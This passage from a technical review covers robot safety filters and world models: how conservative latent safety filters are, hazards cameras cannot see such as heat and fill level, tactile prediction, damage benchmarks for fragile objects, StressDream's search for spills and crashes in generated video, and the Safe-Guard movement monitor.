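### Counting the safe actions that a filter blocks

A filter's low failure rate means little unless we also know how much work it blocked. In a simulated task by Cao and Bansal, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they introduced timing errors between the model and the cameras, the uncertainty-aware filter had the fewest failures, but often because it stalled the arm by repeatedly classifying its situation as unfamiliar and overriding the policy. Their own filter also left more runs unfinished under these errors. They argue that an unfinished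 run is better than a broken vase. That is reasonable for this task, but less so for one where a robot has to stop a pan from burning.

Some of this caution comes from the latent state. When the encoder (the network that turns images into latent states) leaves out something that matters for safety, such as the water level in a mug, the filter must either accept the danger or block safe actions too. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) proves for linear systems that some of these losses rule out any safety guarantee based on the latent state. In its experiments, a cart stayed on its track with 59 of 60 encoders, but the world model's prediction error did not show which encoders could support a useful safety bound. A filter that relies on prediction error, as Cao and Bansal's does, could miss this problem.

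Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found a way to estimate the cost from labelled recordings. They sort similar combinations of latent state and action into cells. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe examples and $b_j$ dangerous ones, the overlap is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

The overlap is the share of safe examples that have at least one dangerous example in their cell. A filter that makes one decision per cell must block all of these safe examples to block every recorded danger. For instance, if a cell holds nine harmless lifts and one spill, the filter has to block all nine lifts to prevent the spill. A real filter can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap is useful for comparing latent states but doesn't predict how many actions a filter would block.

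Mootz and colleagues tested three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block is placed at random. They set each filter to accept about 2% of the dangerous actions. The first design, like the Skittles filter, uses a classifier on the latent state of an already trained world model. In the second, the safety labels also help to train the world model. The third trains a separate network on only the images and the safety labels.

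| Design | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 7% |

The separate network blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two filters, and the ball reached as many goals with it as with no filter. However, the ball made more contacts, mostly with walls, than it did with the other two filters.

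The results differed because the world model's latent state had lost information about the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The first design made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The second distinguished the scenes in 10% of the pairs, and the separate network did so in 86%. The world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, which it could do without keeping track of the block.

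The experiment used one small maze and one world model, and the DINOv2 description in the Skittles filter may well keep more of the scene. But the experiment also shows that a low average miss rate can hide a high miss rate for one kind of danger. The first design missed about 2% of all dangerous actions, as intended, but 15% of those that were dangerous only because of the block, which moves. The average stayed low because most of the dangers in the maze came from the fixed walls, and the filter rarely missed those.

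## Weight, heat and force: damage that a camera does not show

In the maze experiment, the camera could see the block, but the world model's latent state lost track of it. Some damage depends on properties that the camera does not record at all. Wax can look much the same a few degrees above its temperature limit as a few degrees below it, and an opaque bottle looks the same full or empty. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested both cases on a real robot arm.

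### A pan of wax

The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72 °C. The wrist carried a colour camera and an infrared camera, which records temperature. The group made 180 recordings of an operator raising and lowering the pan, and a program labelled the wax as overheated whenever its average brightness in the infrared image corresponded to more than 72 °C. The group trained one world model on both kinds of image and another on colour images alone, then gave each the same kind of safety filter used with the Skittles.

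In the test, the policy left the pan on the hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan early enough, because wax keeps melting for a while after it leaves the heat. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, and the colour-only filter lifted it in three.

The reason is that the colour-only model raised far more false alarms. On held-out recordings, it predicted overheating in 17% of the safe cases, against 0.4% for the model with infrared. Both missed about a fifth of the unsafe cases. In one of the colour-only model's false alarms, the arm was lifting the pan away from the heat. If the model predicts that lifting is as dangerous as staying put, the filter has no basis for choosing to lift.

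In a simulation by the same group, a vehicle had to leave a hot zone before it overheated, but colour images showed burn marks only once it was outside. The colour-only filter learned to keep the vehicle in the zone, where the images showed no burns, and the vehicle overheated.

Kim and colleagues also trained a third model for the wax, which received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, so the infrared camera may be needed only during training. Its timing was still poor. If brightness rises evenly over the infrared camera's range of 57 to 77 °C, the filter with real infrared input intervened at about 71 ± 1.5 °C, and the third model's filter at about 67 ± 4 °C. Apparently, the third model had learned that lifting helps, but not how to estimate the wax's temperature. This did not lower its score, because a filter that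 lifted every pan immediately would also have succeeded in all 20 trials.

### A bottle that may be full

For the other experiment, the group recorded 650 movements in which the arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was empty in half of the movements and held rice in the rest. More than five visible grains counted as a spill, so spilling six grains and emptying the whole bottle received the same label. The group again used two world models, one with only the camera and one that also received the latest reading from a touch sensor on the gripper's finger. The sensor has a soft pad and photographs the pad's deformation from behind.

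The researchers then had a policy pour from a filled bottle 50 times. For each action chunk that caused a spill, they noted the highest spill probability each model had predicted. The camera-only model's highest prediction was below 20% for more than half of these chunks, compared with one chunk for the model with touch.

Ordinary accuracy figures did not show the difference between the two models. On held-out recordings, both missed about 6% of spills and raised false alarms in fewer than 1% of safe cases, probably because most moments are easy, such as when the bottle is upright or the rice is already on the plate. When the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right 75% of the time.

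A tester can compensate for an optimistic model by lowering the probability at which the filter stops the arm. Kim and colleagues set this threshold, $\epsilon$, from the 50 spills. With $p_{(k)}$ as the $k$-th lowest probability that the model gave to a chunk that spilled, and $\alpha$ as the share of spills the filter may let through,

$$\epsilon = p_{(k)}, \qquad k = n + 1 - \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

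For $n = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.12$, $k$ is 6. If a new spill is of the same kind as the 50, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the sixth lowest is at most 6 in 51, or just under 12%. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model, so the camera-only model's filter has to stop the arm when the predicted chance of a spill reaches 2%.

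With these thresholds, both filters let 14% of filled bottles spill. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch blocked 40% of attempts and the camera-only filter blocked 82%.

### Why more video does not help

Let $x$ be what the cameras show, $a$ the action, and $h$ something they do not show, such as the fill level. The best prediction anyone can make from the video is an average over the possible values of $h$:

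$$P(\text{damage} \mid x, a) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, P(\text{damage} \mid x, h, a)$$

If half the bottles are full, and a certain tilt always empties a full one, the answer is 0.5. Another million videos of opaque bottles would only make that 0.5 more exact. To do better, the model needs something that changes $P(h \mid x)$, such as a touch reading or earlier footage of somebody filling the bottle. (The camera-only model's predictions were mostly far below 0.5. Part of this may be sound inference, since a bottle that is already tilted and has spilled nothing is more likely to be empty. The rest is error.)

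Grip force, temperature and brittleness can all take the place of $h$. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) describes two identical frames of a robot hand around a cup. The model predicts that the cup will rise with the hand if the fingertips register contact, and stay on the table otherwise. The researchers trained it on 124 demonstrations, including failures, and compared it with a vision-only version on five tasks. Adding touch reduced error in the predicted paths of moving objects by about 33% and false predicted movement of untouched objects by about 29%. The tasks involved cubes, fruit and cloth, and the researchers did not measure damage.

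Kim and colleagues suggest a way to check in advance how much a sensor reveals. With $Y$ as the safety label, $X$ as the observation and $H$ as entropy, they estimate

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

which is 0 if the observation says nothing about the label and 1 if it settles it. For the wax, colour images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. A classifier using colour images alone was right 87% of the time, which sounds respectable until one looks at its balanced accuracy of 63%. The check has a blind spot, though. Colour images of the rice scored 0.96, because a spill is easy to see once it has happened, and the score concerns only the present moment.

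### Models that predict touch

A world model for a robot with a touch sensor also has to predict what the sensor will register. *TouchWorld* (2026), which predicts the touch readings a robot should get when it reaches its next subgoal, reports one of the few direct comparisons with recorded pressure. It predicted the timing of contact correctly 86.3% of the time, compared with 70.4% for simply copying the current reading. The predicted and real pressure maps overlapped by only 43.8%, compared with 24.6% for the copy. Predicting when a finger will touch an egg is useful, but predicting whether the shell will break also requires predicting the pressure.

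Force is difficult to predict partly because a tiny movement can change it a lot. In an experiment from *ACTS* (2026), a touch sensor moves 21.7 millimetres towards a block, making contact after 20.1 millimetres. A model that received only the movement predicted a blank touch image. A second model also received the measured change in force, which added the equivalent of 1.2 millimetres, and predicted the imprint of the block. The blank image scored slightly better on pixel error, which penalises a faint imprint in slightly the wrong place more than a missing one. This is the fumbled-cup problem in a touch image. A policy that commands only positions would not supply the force that the second model needed.

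Changes in force also give some warning of a release, and a simple contact switch would miss that warning. In the recordings used in *Dexterous Tactile World Model* (2026), the hand let go within the first predicted chunk in 7% of cases when its grip was steady and in 16% when its grip was weakening.

### Potato chips and tofu

A small error in grip force can drop or damage a fragile object. In the trials reported in *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (2026), a gripper needed at least 0.5 newtons to hold a piece of tofu, and its controller capped the force at about 1.7 newtons. Both forces are less than the weight of a 180-gram apple.

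In *TacWAM*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm pick up potato chips and put them on a plate. A trial failed if the chip broke or fell. Their model, which learns to predict future touch and force while it learns to act, succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. Two vision-only models succeeded in 10% and 15%, and often failed because they squeezed too hard or missed the chip. Two other models that used touch succeeded in 45% and 50%.

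This is good evidence that touch helps a robot handle fragile things, but much weaker evidence that the model can predict breakage. The success rate counts broken and dropped chips alike as failures, and the group compared predicted force with measured force only for wiping a whiteboard and twirling pens. The touch predictions also do not depend on the actions the model chooses, so nobody could use them to check whether a different grip would break the chip.

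*TacPAC* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a robot gains from predicting touch and how much from sensing it. On five real tasks, including handling chips and fruit, average success rose from 22% without touch to 64% with the full system. Predicting touch in advance gave only about a third of that gain. Most of the rest came from comparing the prediction with live sensor readings and correcting the movement as it happened. This is a problem for testing in a world model, where there is no physical contact. A policy that relies on touch would receive generated readings, and if those were wrong, it would make the wrong corrections to its grip on an egg, for example.

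### What an eggshell tells a camera

People often judge fragility by eye. Most can tell by looking at an eggshell that they should handle it gently. In the formula above, recognising the egg narrows $P(h \mid x)$ a good deal. The wax example supports this up to a point, since the model trained to reconstruct infrared images correctly identified lifting as the right move from colour alone.

*ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robot policies use such cues, with objects chosen because their appearance provides them. The policies ran in conventional simulators, which treat an egg as a rigid object. For each recorded grasp $g$, a separate program then used the object's shape and published material data to compute $F_{\text{dmg}}(g)$, the smallest force that would damage the object where it was gripped. The grasp counts as damaging if the recorded force exceeds that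 value. The table gives the average over ten public policies on one of the two simulated robots.

| Object | Task completed | Completed without predicted damage |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 45% | 1% |
| Boiled potato | 60% | 1% |
| Paper cup | 33% | 3% |
| Strawberry | 55% | 9% |
| Cherry tomato | 73% | 65% |
| Walnut | 57% | 57% |

The policies did not use the visible cue and closed the gripper almost fully on nearly everything, largely because the standard recordings used to train them label the gripper only as open or closed. Park and colleagues retrained one policy with a suitable grip for each kind of object. On the more fragile objects, safe completions rose from 14% to 25%, although completions of any kind fell from 71% to 39%. The boiled potato, which had never survived a completed task, now survived every one. Paper cups still never survived, because the new labels used "cup" for both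 paper and plastic.

So a policy can infer a lot from appearance once its training data connect appearance to the right force. These were policies, not world models, and a world model might learn the connection more easily from recordings of crushed cups. But recognising an object doesn't reveal how hard the gripper is squeezing it, and where the gripper holds it also matters. Small plastic portion cups survived 57% of completed tasks on one simulated robot and 7% on the other. Park and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the damage threshold depends on where the gripper holds the cup.

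The benchmark's damage figures are themselves predictions. The eggshell model came within 8 to 21% of measured breaking loads for half shells, but nobody has yet checked the benchmark's results by having a real robot grip real eggs. The benchmark also leaves out drops and impacts.

### Breakage in generated video

The closest thing to a world model of breakage is a video generator for tearing. Nguyen, Zhang and Bhattad (2026), in *FracGen*, start from a single picture of an object, such as a cake or a rubber toy, and generate a video of it being pulled apart. The training videos come from a simulator that tracks damage $d$ at every point of the object. With $\lambda$ as the largest stretch at that point,

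$$d = \frac{\lambda - \lambda_{\text{onset}}}{\lambda_{\text{crit}} - \lambda_{\text{onset}}}$$

held between 0 and 1, and never allowed to fall again. At 1 the material has failed. The model also learned to generate maps of strain, stress and damage alongside the video. On four objects absent from its training, its videos stretched in nearly the right direction (0.95 on a scale where the best competing model scored 0.43).

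The user has to supply $\lambda_{\text{onset}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{crit}}$, along with the stiffness and the pull. *FracGen* can therefore show how the cake would tear if it gave way at a certain stretch, but it can't predict whether the cake would give way, which is what a safety tester wants to know. The ceramic jars in *SceneAgent* had the same limitation. The ground truth in *FracGen*'s test came from a simulator, and the work leaves out brittle fracture and impact, which is how glasses and plates usually break.

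There is less evidence on glass. *Miller-Index-Based Latent Crystallographic Fracture Plane Reasoning and generation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes generated sequences of breaking glass, but judges them only by whether the cracks and fragments look right. In their robot video benchmark, Chu and colleagues score whether shapes and deformations suit the material. The best generator, Kling 3.0, passed in 98% of its videos, and Cosmos 3 passed in 68%. A video of a glass hitting the floor could pass this test whether the glass shatters or survives.

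Hand-built simulators can at least put a number on severity. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give every object a health score that starts at 100 and falls with excessive force, heat or contact with liquid. For mechanical damage, the loss at each step is

$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda\, \max(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\ 0)$$

where $F_{\parallel}$ is the contact force along the object's acceleration, as in a knock, and $F_{\perp}$ the rest, as in a squeeze. $E$ is the load the object tolerates, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage builds up beyond it. A well-known policy, NVIDIA's GR00T, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of runs, but did so without damage in only 4%.

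People set the tolerances by hand, so a health of 40 does not correspond to a fixed amount of cracking or repair cost. The scores were still useful for training. Balaji and colleagues removed damaging demonstrations from the training data, trained a policy on the rest, and ran it on a real arm that shelved a cereal box and poured water. This policy behaved unsafely in 15% of runs, compared with 75% for a policy trained on demonstrations collected without damage feedback. The real-arm test covered only what people could see, such as a toppled bottle or water on a laptop.

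No published study seems to have compared a world model's predictions of breakage with what then happened to real objects, so the recall and false alarm rate of these models for broken glasses or crushed eggs are unknown. Park and colleagues give the cost of replacing broken objects and the danger from fragments as reasons to work in simulation. These obstacles are serious for wine glasses but minor for eggs, crackers and paper cups. A laboratory could have a robot arm grip a few hundred of these cheaper objects at different forces, record which ones broke, and test whether a world model can predict each result from the moment before the gripper closed.

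## Steering a world model towards spills and crashes

When a camera cannot show how full a bag is, a world model can at best generate a spill in some of its videos and not in others. A tester who watches ten of them may still see no spill. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to search for the harmful outcome. The user names an event, such as coffee beans spilling or a car crash, and the program looks for a video in which the same opening picture and actions lead to it.

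### Searching through the noise

In the diffusion models that Seo and colleagues used, the denoising steps are deterministic, so the starting noise $\epsilon$, the opening frames and the robot's actions together determine the whole video. Changing only the noise can make the beans spill instead of staying in the bag.

An ordinary test draws the noise at random. If one noise sample in 500 leads to a spill, ten random videos have about a 2% chance of including one, and a tester would need about 1,150 videos for a 90% chance of seeing one. The driving model in this study takes one to two minutes per video on a high-end graphics processor, so generating 1,150 videos would take between 19 and 38 hours for a single sequence of actions.

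StressDream changes the noise step by step instead.

1. The program draws random noise and generates a video from it.
2. Qwen, a vision-language model, watches the video and answers a yes/no question, such as whether any beans spilled. The program turns the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

$$C = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

3. The program works out how to change each number in the noise to raise the score, and changes all of them slightly.
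4. It generates a new video from the new noise and repeats the process, 10 times for the robot arm and 20 times for driving. It keeps the video with the highest score.

The score is about −3.9 if Qwen gives "yes" a probability of 2%, and about +2.2 if it gives 90%. Even a change from 2% to 3% is enough for the program to determine which direction to move in. Random sampling doesn't use this information, because each draw is independent of the previous ones.

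Step 3 uses a shortcut because the exact calculation, which runs backwards through all 50 denoising steps, takes too much memory with the driving model. The program works out how each part of the finished video should change to raise the score, then applies a scaled version of that change to the corresponding part of the noise. This assumes that each part of the noise mainly affects the same part of the video. The shortcut worked better than the exact calculation on the robot-arm model, where the latter did not raise the score at all. Seo and colleagues suspect that the exact calculation failed because rounding errors build up over the 50 steps.

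Steering finds rare events faster than random sampling. On five driving clips with events such as a pedestrian crossing or a collision, 20 steering steps produced a video that matched the description better than the best of 40 random videos. Steering takes about half an hour per clip, while generating 40 random videos takes 40 to 80 minutes.

### Keeping the noise typical

If a program can change the noise freely, it can raise the score by using noise that a random draw would never produce. The video model was never trained on noise like this and can turn it into absurd videos. In the paper's examples, people blur or turn into vehicles.

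Typical noise is easy to recognise because it contains so many numbers. The noise for the robot-arm model has $D = 57{,}600$ of them, each drawn from a standard bell curve. The length of the whole list, $\lVert\epsilon\rVert$, is then almost exactly $\sqrt{D} = 240$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. A list of zeros is the single most probable point, but its length is 0 and no random draw will ever come near it. StressDream therefore adds a penalty for unusual length:

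$$C_{\text{norm}} = -\left(\lVert\epsilon\rVert - \sqrt{D}\right)^2$$

If the length still drifts more than 3 from $\sqrt{D}$, the program rescales the noise.

Checking the length alone would not catch a regular pattern, such as stripes, so the program adds two more penalties. For the first, it shuffles the numbers, cuts them into short lists and checks that the entries vary equally and independently. For the second, it checks that the noise has about the same power at every spatial frequency, so that neither broad patches nor fine ripples stand out.

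The constraint limits how the program can change a scene. In one driving clip, the researchers steered the model towards a smaller gap between the car and the vehicle ahead. The vehicle ahead stayed where it was as the car approached when the constraint was on, but its distorted shape slid backwards when the constraint was off.

Passing all three checks does not prove that an outcome is likely or even possible in reality, and a steered video does not show how often the outcome would occur. The best evidence that the constraint excludes impossible outcomes comes from a simulation simple enough to check.

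### A car that sometimes turns the wrong way

The simulated car moves at 1 metre per second through an area three metres wide, with a forbidden circle 25 centimetres in radius at the centre. The steering may reverse at every step, which lasts a twentieth of a second. The chance of a reversal is 20% according to the paper, but 40% according to the project's page on the experiment, *Naughty Dubins Car*. Because of these reversals, the same commands can take the car past the circle on one run and into it on the next.

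Suppose the car enters the circle only if the steering reverses at four particular steps. If the chance of a reversal is 20% at each step, the chance of all four is 0.16%, so ten random videos from even a perfect world model would almost certainly not show this failure. The researchers could find such cases because they had the car's exact equations. They took 5,000 sequences of commands, ran each one 10,000 times, and counted a sequence as able to fail if at least one run entered the circle. They found 2,147 sequences that could fail and 2,853 that apparently could not.

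The world model was trained on 4,000 random drives. Drives continued if the car entered the circle, so the model could learn what entering it looks like. A small network, rather than Qwen, scored the generated pictures, and it was trained on the true distances.

Steering found a way into the circle for 88.8% of the sequences that could fail and 7.2% of those that could not. That is about 240 misses and 205 false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 91%. Some of the false alarms may be correct predictions, because a sequence that enters the circle once in 10,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of never entering it in 10,000 attempts. Random sampling also raised few false alarms, but it missed more failures, even with ten samples per sequence.

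Without the constraint on the noise, steering produced far more false alarms. On average, the videos it produced put the car closer to the circle's centre than the real car could get. A separate score for how much the generated pictures differed from the training data was 167 for random videos, 172 for steering with the constraint and 697 for steering without it. The length penalty mattered most, since removing it alone raised the score to 206, while removing only the frequency check made no real difference.

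This is one of the few tests of a world model that count both kinds of error against a known truth, and the result is good. But the problem is much easier than a spill. Entering the circle has no physical effect, so the model never has to generate an impact or a falling object. The noise has 1,024 numbers instead of tens of thousands, and the scoring network was made for this one scene.

### Beans, blocks and a knife

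For the tests with a robot arm, the researchers used Ctrl-World, a model by Guo and colleagues that predicts three camera views from the arm's commands. They trained it further on recordings of successful and failed attempts at six tasks.

| Task | Recordings | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stack one Jenga block on another | 250 | The block falls or never gets there |
| Put a knife in a light bowl | 170 | The knife falls out or the bowl tips over |
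| Take a knife from under a spoon on a plate | 200 | The knife stays or the spoon falls off |
| Pour coffee beans from a cup into a bowl | 100 | Any bean lands on the table |
| Put an open bag of coffee beans in a container | 170 | Any bean leaves the bag |
| Put an open bag of gummy bears in a container | 150 | Any sweet leaves the bag |

To test this, the group collected 100 recordings of failures and gave the model the opening images and recorded actions from each. People then judged whether each generated video showed a success or a failure. Recall rose from 54% without steering to 94% with it. Using human judges matters because this kind of search can raise a vision-language model's score without meaningfully changing the video, which Seo and colleagues occasionally saw.

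Even the 54% was probably due in part to the failures in the training data. When Xu and colleagues adapted Ctrl-World only to successful demonstrations, it missed most failures, although they used different tasks and a different measure.

Recall here also includes harmless failures, such as leaving the knife on the plate. The judges recorded only success or failure, not severity, so a video in which the bowl tips over would count as correct even if the bowl had actually stayed upright and the knife had fallen out.

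The search can also miss failures that the model can generate. It only refines its starting noise, and always moves it much less than the distance between two random draws. The arm model generates one second at a time, so the program optimises each second before the next is generated. If a bag has to tilt in the first second for the beans to spill in the third, the first second's score may not favour the tilt. So a search that finds no spill is only moderate evidence that the actions are safe.

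### Successful runs that turned into failures

Seo and colleagues also tried the search on recordings in which the task had succeeded, to see whether it would turn harmless runs into failures. Steering produced a failure in some of these recordings but not all, and the appendix charts the share for each task. The researchers argue that this share is not strictly a false alarm rate, because a risky movement can succeed by luck. They add that many of the flagged recordings do look risky.

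The argument is sound but has limits. In the coffee bag task, the camera shows only part of what is in the bag, and the amount varies. A quick lift that spilled nothing may have succeeded because the bag was nearly empty. Changing the starting noise can change how full the bag is in the generated video, so the search may have found a video in which the bag is full. A tester would want to know that the same lift might spill coffee from a full bag.

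But the same argument could excuse any false alarm. If a flagged recording that ended well counts as a lucky escape, no successful run can show that the model was wrong. Telling lucky runs from safe ones would require repeating the flagged movements on the real arm with different amounts of coffee, as the researchers did with the simulated car. They report no such repeats. Twenty repeats without a spill would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a spill rate above about 14%, so finding out whether a movement is safe would take many repeats.

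### Using the flagged runs to retrain a policy

Some indirect evidence suggests that the flagged runs were risky. The group retrained π0.5, a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on 40 successful demonstrations per task, once with all demonstrations weighted equally and once with weights set by the steering program. To set the weights, the program steered the generated video of each demonstration towards failure. A demonstration kept a weight of 1 if its video still showed success and got 0.1 if the video showed failure. The weight affected both how often training used a demonstration and how much it counted each time, so a flagged demonstration may have had only about a hundredth of the influence of an unflagged one.

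The policy trained with equal weights succeeded in 39% of its runs, while the policy trained with steered weights succeeded in 71% and did better on every task. Each policy had 20 runs per task. An improvement this large would be surprising if the search had flagged demonstrations at random, because the second policy would then mostly have lost useful training data.

The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from steering, because the first policy did not use the world model at all. Ordinary random videos might also have identified many of the risky demonstrations. A third policy, trained with weights from those videos, would have tested this. A 71% success rate also means that in 29% of runs the robot spilled or dropped something, or did not finish the task.

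### A model that had never trained on crashes

The most informative experiment in the paper steered two versions of Vista towards a collision between cars. Vista is a world model that predicts 2.5 seconds of video from a car's front camera, given the path the car will take. The original version had not been trained on collisions. The second version was trained further on driving recordings that included dashcam footage of crashes.

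The original version could not produce a collision. Even with steering, its videos matched the description of a collision less well than random, unsteered videos from the crash-trained version. In one example, two cars are about to meet, and the original version makes one of them disappear. The crash-trained version, starting from a similar moment, shows the impact.

Steering can make a rare event easier to find, but it cannot produce one that the model has not learned to generate. A tester who searched the original model for crashes would have found none, whether the policy was careful or reckless.

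The experiment also bears on whether general video can teach a world model about accidents. Vista was built from Stable Video Diffusion, the same general video generator that Ctrl-World started from. Any crashes in that generator's training data did not enable Vista to generate a crash from the driver's viewpoint. A current generator could well do better than Stable Video Diffusion, which dates from 2023, but a developer would have to test this, because a model that makes cars vanish can still produce attractive video of ordinary traffic.

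The comparison does not isolate the effect of crash footage, because the second version's extra training combined Nexar's collision data with two sets of more general driving recordings. A third version, trained on the same material without the crashes, would have separated the effect of crashes from that of more ordinary traffic. Seo and colleagues also do not say whether they excluded the 200 crash clips in their test set from the extra training. If they did not, the crash-trained version's results may partly reflect memorization. Neither problem explains why the original version removes a car just before the impact. Interactive video models make the same kind of error when they remove an obstacle as the camera reaches it.

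The driving tests do not give a false alarm rate, because nobody steered the crash-trained model on ordinary, safe drives to see how often it would produce a crash that could not have happened. In addition to the 200 crashes, the group used 100 clips in which a named event, such as a cyclist crossing or a vehicle merging, happened within the next 2.5 seconds. Automatic judges rated how well each generated video matched the description.

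### Sticky sweets and a closed bag

For the robot arm, the researchers did test cases where the named event should not happen. They steered three scenes towards a spill: an open bag of coffee beans, a closed bag of them, and an open bag of sticky gummy bears. Only the open coffee bag spilled, so the constraint stopped the program from drawing beans on the table just because they were in the question.

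These are only single examples, and they have two possible explanations. The model may have learned that a closed bag holds its contents, or it may be unable to show a closed bag spilling because it never trained on one, just as the original Vista could not show a crash. Either way, it would produce the same correct video for an intact bag. If the bag's seam were about to split, the first kind of model might still show a spill when steered towards one, but the second kind would not.

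The gummy bears are a better control here because the model had trained on 150 recordings of that task. Seo and colleagues describe them as heavier and stickier than coffee beans, with a smaller risk of spilling. If the recordings include movements that would have spilled coffee beans but left the gummy bears in the bag, the model could have learned the difference from those examples, rather than from never having seen gummy bears fall.

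Seo's thesis, *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models* (2026), treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately. StressDream deals with chance, where the model has learned several possible outcomes and the tester wants to see the bad one. For outcomes the model has not learned, the thesis relies on detecting unfamiliar predictions, as in the uncertainty-aware filter that Seo tested on a Jenga tower. A tester could combine the two, and trust a search that finds no bad outcome only where the predictions are familiar. But that would not help with the split seam, because a closed bag looks familiar whether or not its seam will hold.

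### Where crash footage comes from

Driving has an advantage over household robotics because so many people film it. Cars in the United States crash about once every 535,000 miles, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication. At that rate, a million cars with dashcams, each driven 10,000 miles a year, would record nearly 19,000 crashes annually. Many drivers buy dashcams to have evidence if they crash. A collection like Nexar's can therefore exist without anyone staging an accident.

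Waymo's cars have covered nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. At the average US rate, that distance would include about 370 crashes of all kinds, and hardly any of a particular unusual kind. Waymo therefore relies on what Genie 3, the basis of its world model, learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can steer the model by changing the road layout, placing other vehicles, or describing a scene in words. Published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a car carrying badly balanced furniture, and a vehicle ahead that drives into tree branches. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

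Most of Waymo's examples put a hazard in front of the car and test how the driving software responds. The engineers choose the elephant, so the model only has to make it look and move realistically for a few seconds, without predicting that it will appear. Generating events that Waymo's fleet never recorded therefore need not conflict with the Vista result. The vehicle that hits the branches is closer to a prediction of damage, but Waymo shows it as an example and gives no figures on how accurately the model predicts contact, or how often it shows a crash that would not have happened.

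Wayve, a British developer of driving software, uses its models in a similar way. Its *GAIA-2* (2025) generates video from several cameras at once, covering common and rare situations on roads in Britain, the United States and Germany. James (2025) reports that Wayve built the successor, GAIA-3, specifically for evaluation, because real hazards are rare and unsafe to reproduce. It is not yet clear whether models like GAIA-3 are good enough for formal safety evaluation. According to EVMagz, Wayve and the University of Warwick are investigating this in a government-funded project called DriveSafeSim.

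Driving models are also getting faster, which would make steering more practical. OmniDreams (NVIDIA, 2026) generates driving video in real time while the driving software reacts to it. Seo and colleagues used fixed sequences of actions, not a policy that responds to each new frame. When a policy chooses the actions, changing the noise in one second of video also changes what the policy does in the next, so the program would have to generate many more videos per search.

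The dashcam approach does not transfer directly to household robots. Vista describes a car's actions by four points on its future path, which software can estimate from the video itself. The arm model needs the position of every joint and the state of the gripper, and a phone video of somebody dropping a plate contains neither. There is also no large collection of accident footage from home robots. The 1,040 recordings behind the spill tests came from people steering an arm, and they used coffee beans, which are cheap and easy to sweep up. Making the same number of recordings with wine glasses would cost more and require more cleaning up.

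## Causing accidents on purpose to train a safety monitor

Household robots have no archive of recorded accidents like the dashcam footage available for cars, but a laboratory can produce accidents by altering good movements so that they go wrong. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for *WAtcher* in two simulators and on a real robot arm. They used the results to train Safe-Guard, a monitor that checks each movement before the robot makes it, partly by using a generated video of the predicted outcome.

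### Spoiling good movements

The accidents start from expert demonstrations, which an automatic pipeline turns into training examples. The demonstrations come from two simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin (which simulates two-armed robots) and LIBERO, and from a physical arm.

1. A program picks a moment in a demonstration and notes the camera views, the robot's state and the action chunk that comes next.
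2. It alters the chunk to make new candidates, some dangerous and some harmless.
3. The robot executes each candidate, and the software records physical events such as contacts and losses of support.
4. Fixed rules turn those events into a label, and a language-model agent reviews the ambiguous cases.

This produced 25,434 examples, of which 7,392 (29%) are risky. The hazards include collisions involving a two-armed robot, a mug hitting the rack it should hang on, objects slipping or falling, and a knife moving towards a hand.

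Xu and colleagues also altered successful demonstrations, but they labelled each run by whether the task failed. Shan and colleagues labelled the physical events, whether or not the task succeeded.

In both datasets, candidates that start from the same state can have different labels, so a model must use the commands to predict the label. In one RoboTwin scene, for example, a robot can move a bowl safely with one chunk of commands and cause an accident with another.

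A fall is labeled as an accident only if it happens during the chunk, which lasts about a second, or within half a second after the gripper releases the object. Accidents that take longer to develop are labeled safe. The detection scores also treat each hazard as either present or absent, so they do not measure severity.

### A video before every movement

The robot's policy is a world-action model, a single system that chooses actions and generates video of what should happen next. It has about a billion parameters, 0.8 billion of them in the video part. Safe-Guard is a separate network with only 1.7 million parameters.

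Before the robot moves, the policy proposes a chunk of 16 commands. The video part generates small future frames, 160 by 192 pixels, showing the outcome of those commands. It uses only two denoising steps because generating a better picture would take too long. Safe-Guard then combines the current camera views, the robot's state, the commands and the generated frames into one risk score. If the score is low, the robot executes the chunk. Otherwise, it makes a short retreat and the policy plans again. The policy takes 92 milliseconds per decision, and the check adds 32 milliseconds.

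Safe-Guard checks only the next chunk, whereas the Skittles filter checked whether any later action could still prevent a spill. A robot could therefore pass every Safe-Guard check and still end up in a position where every remaining option is bad.

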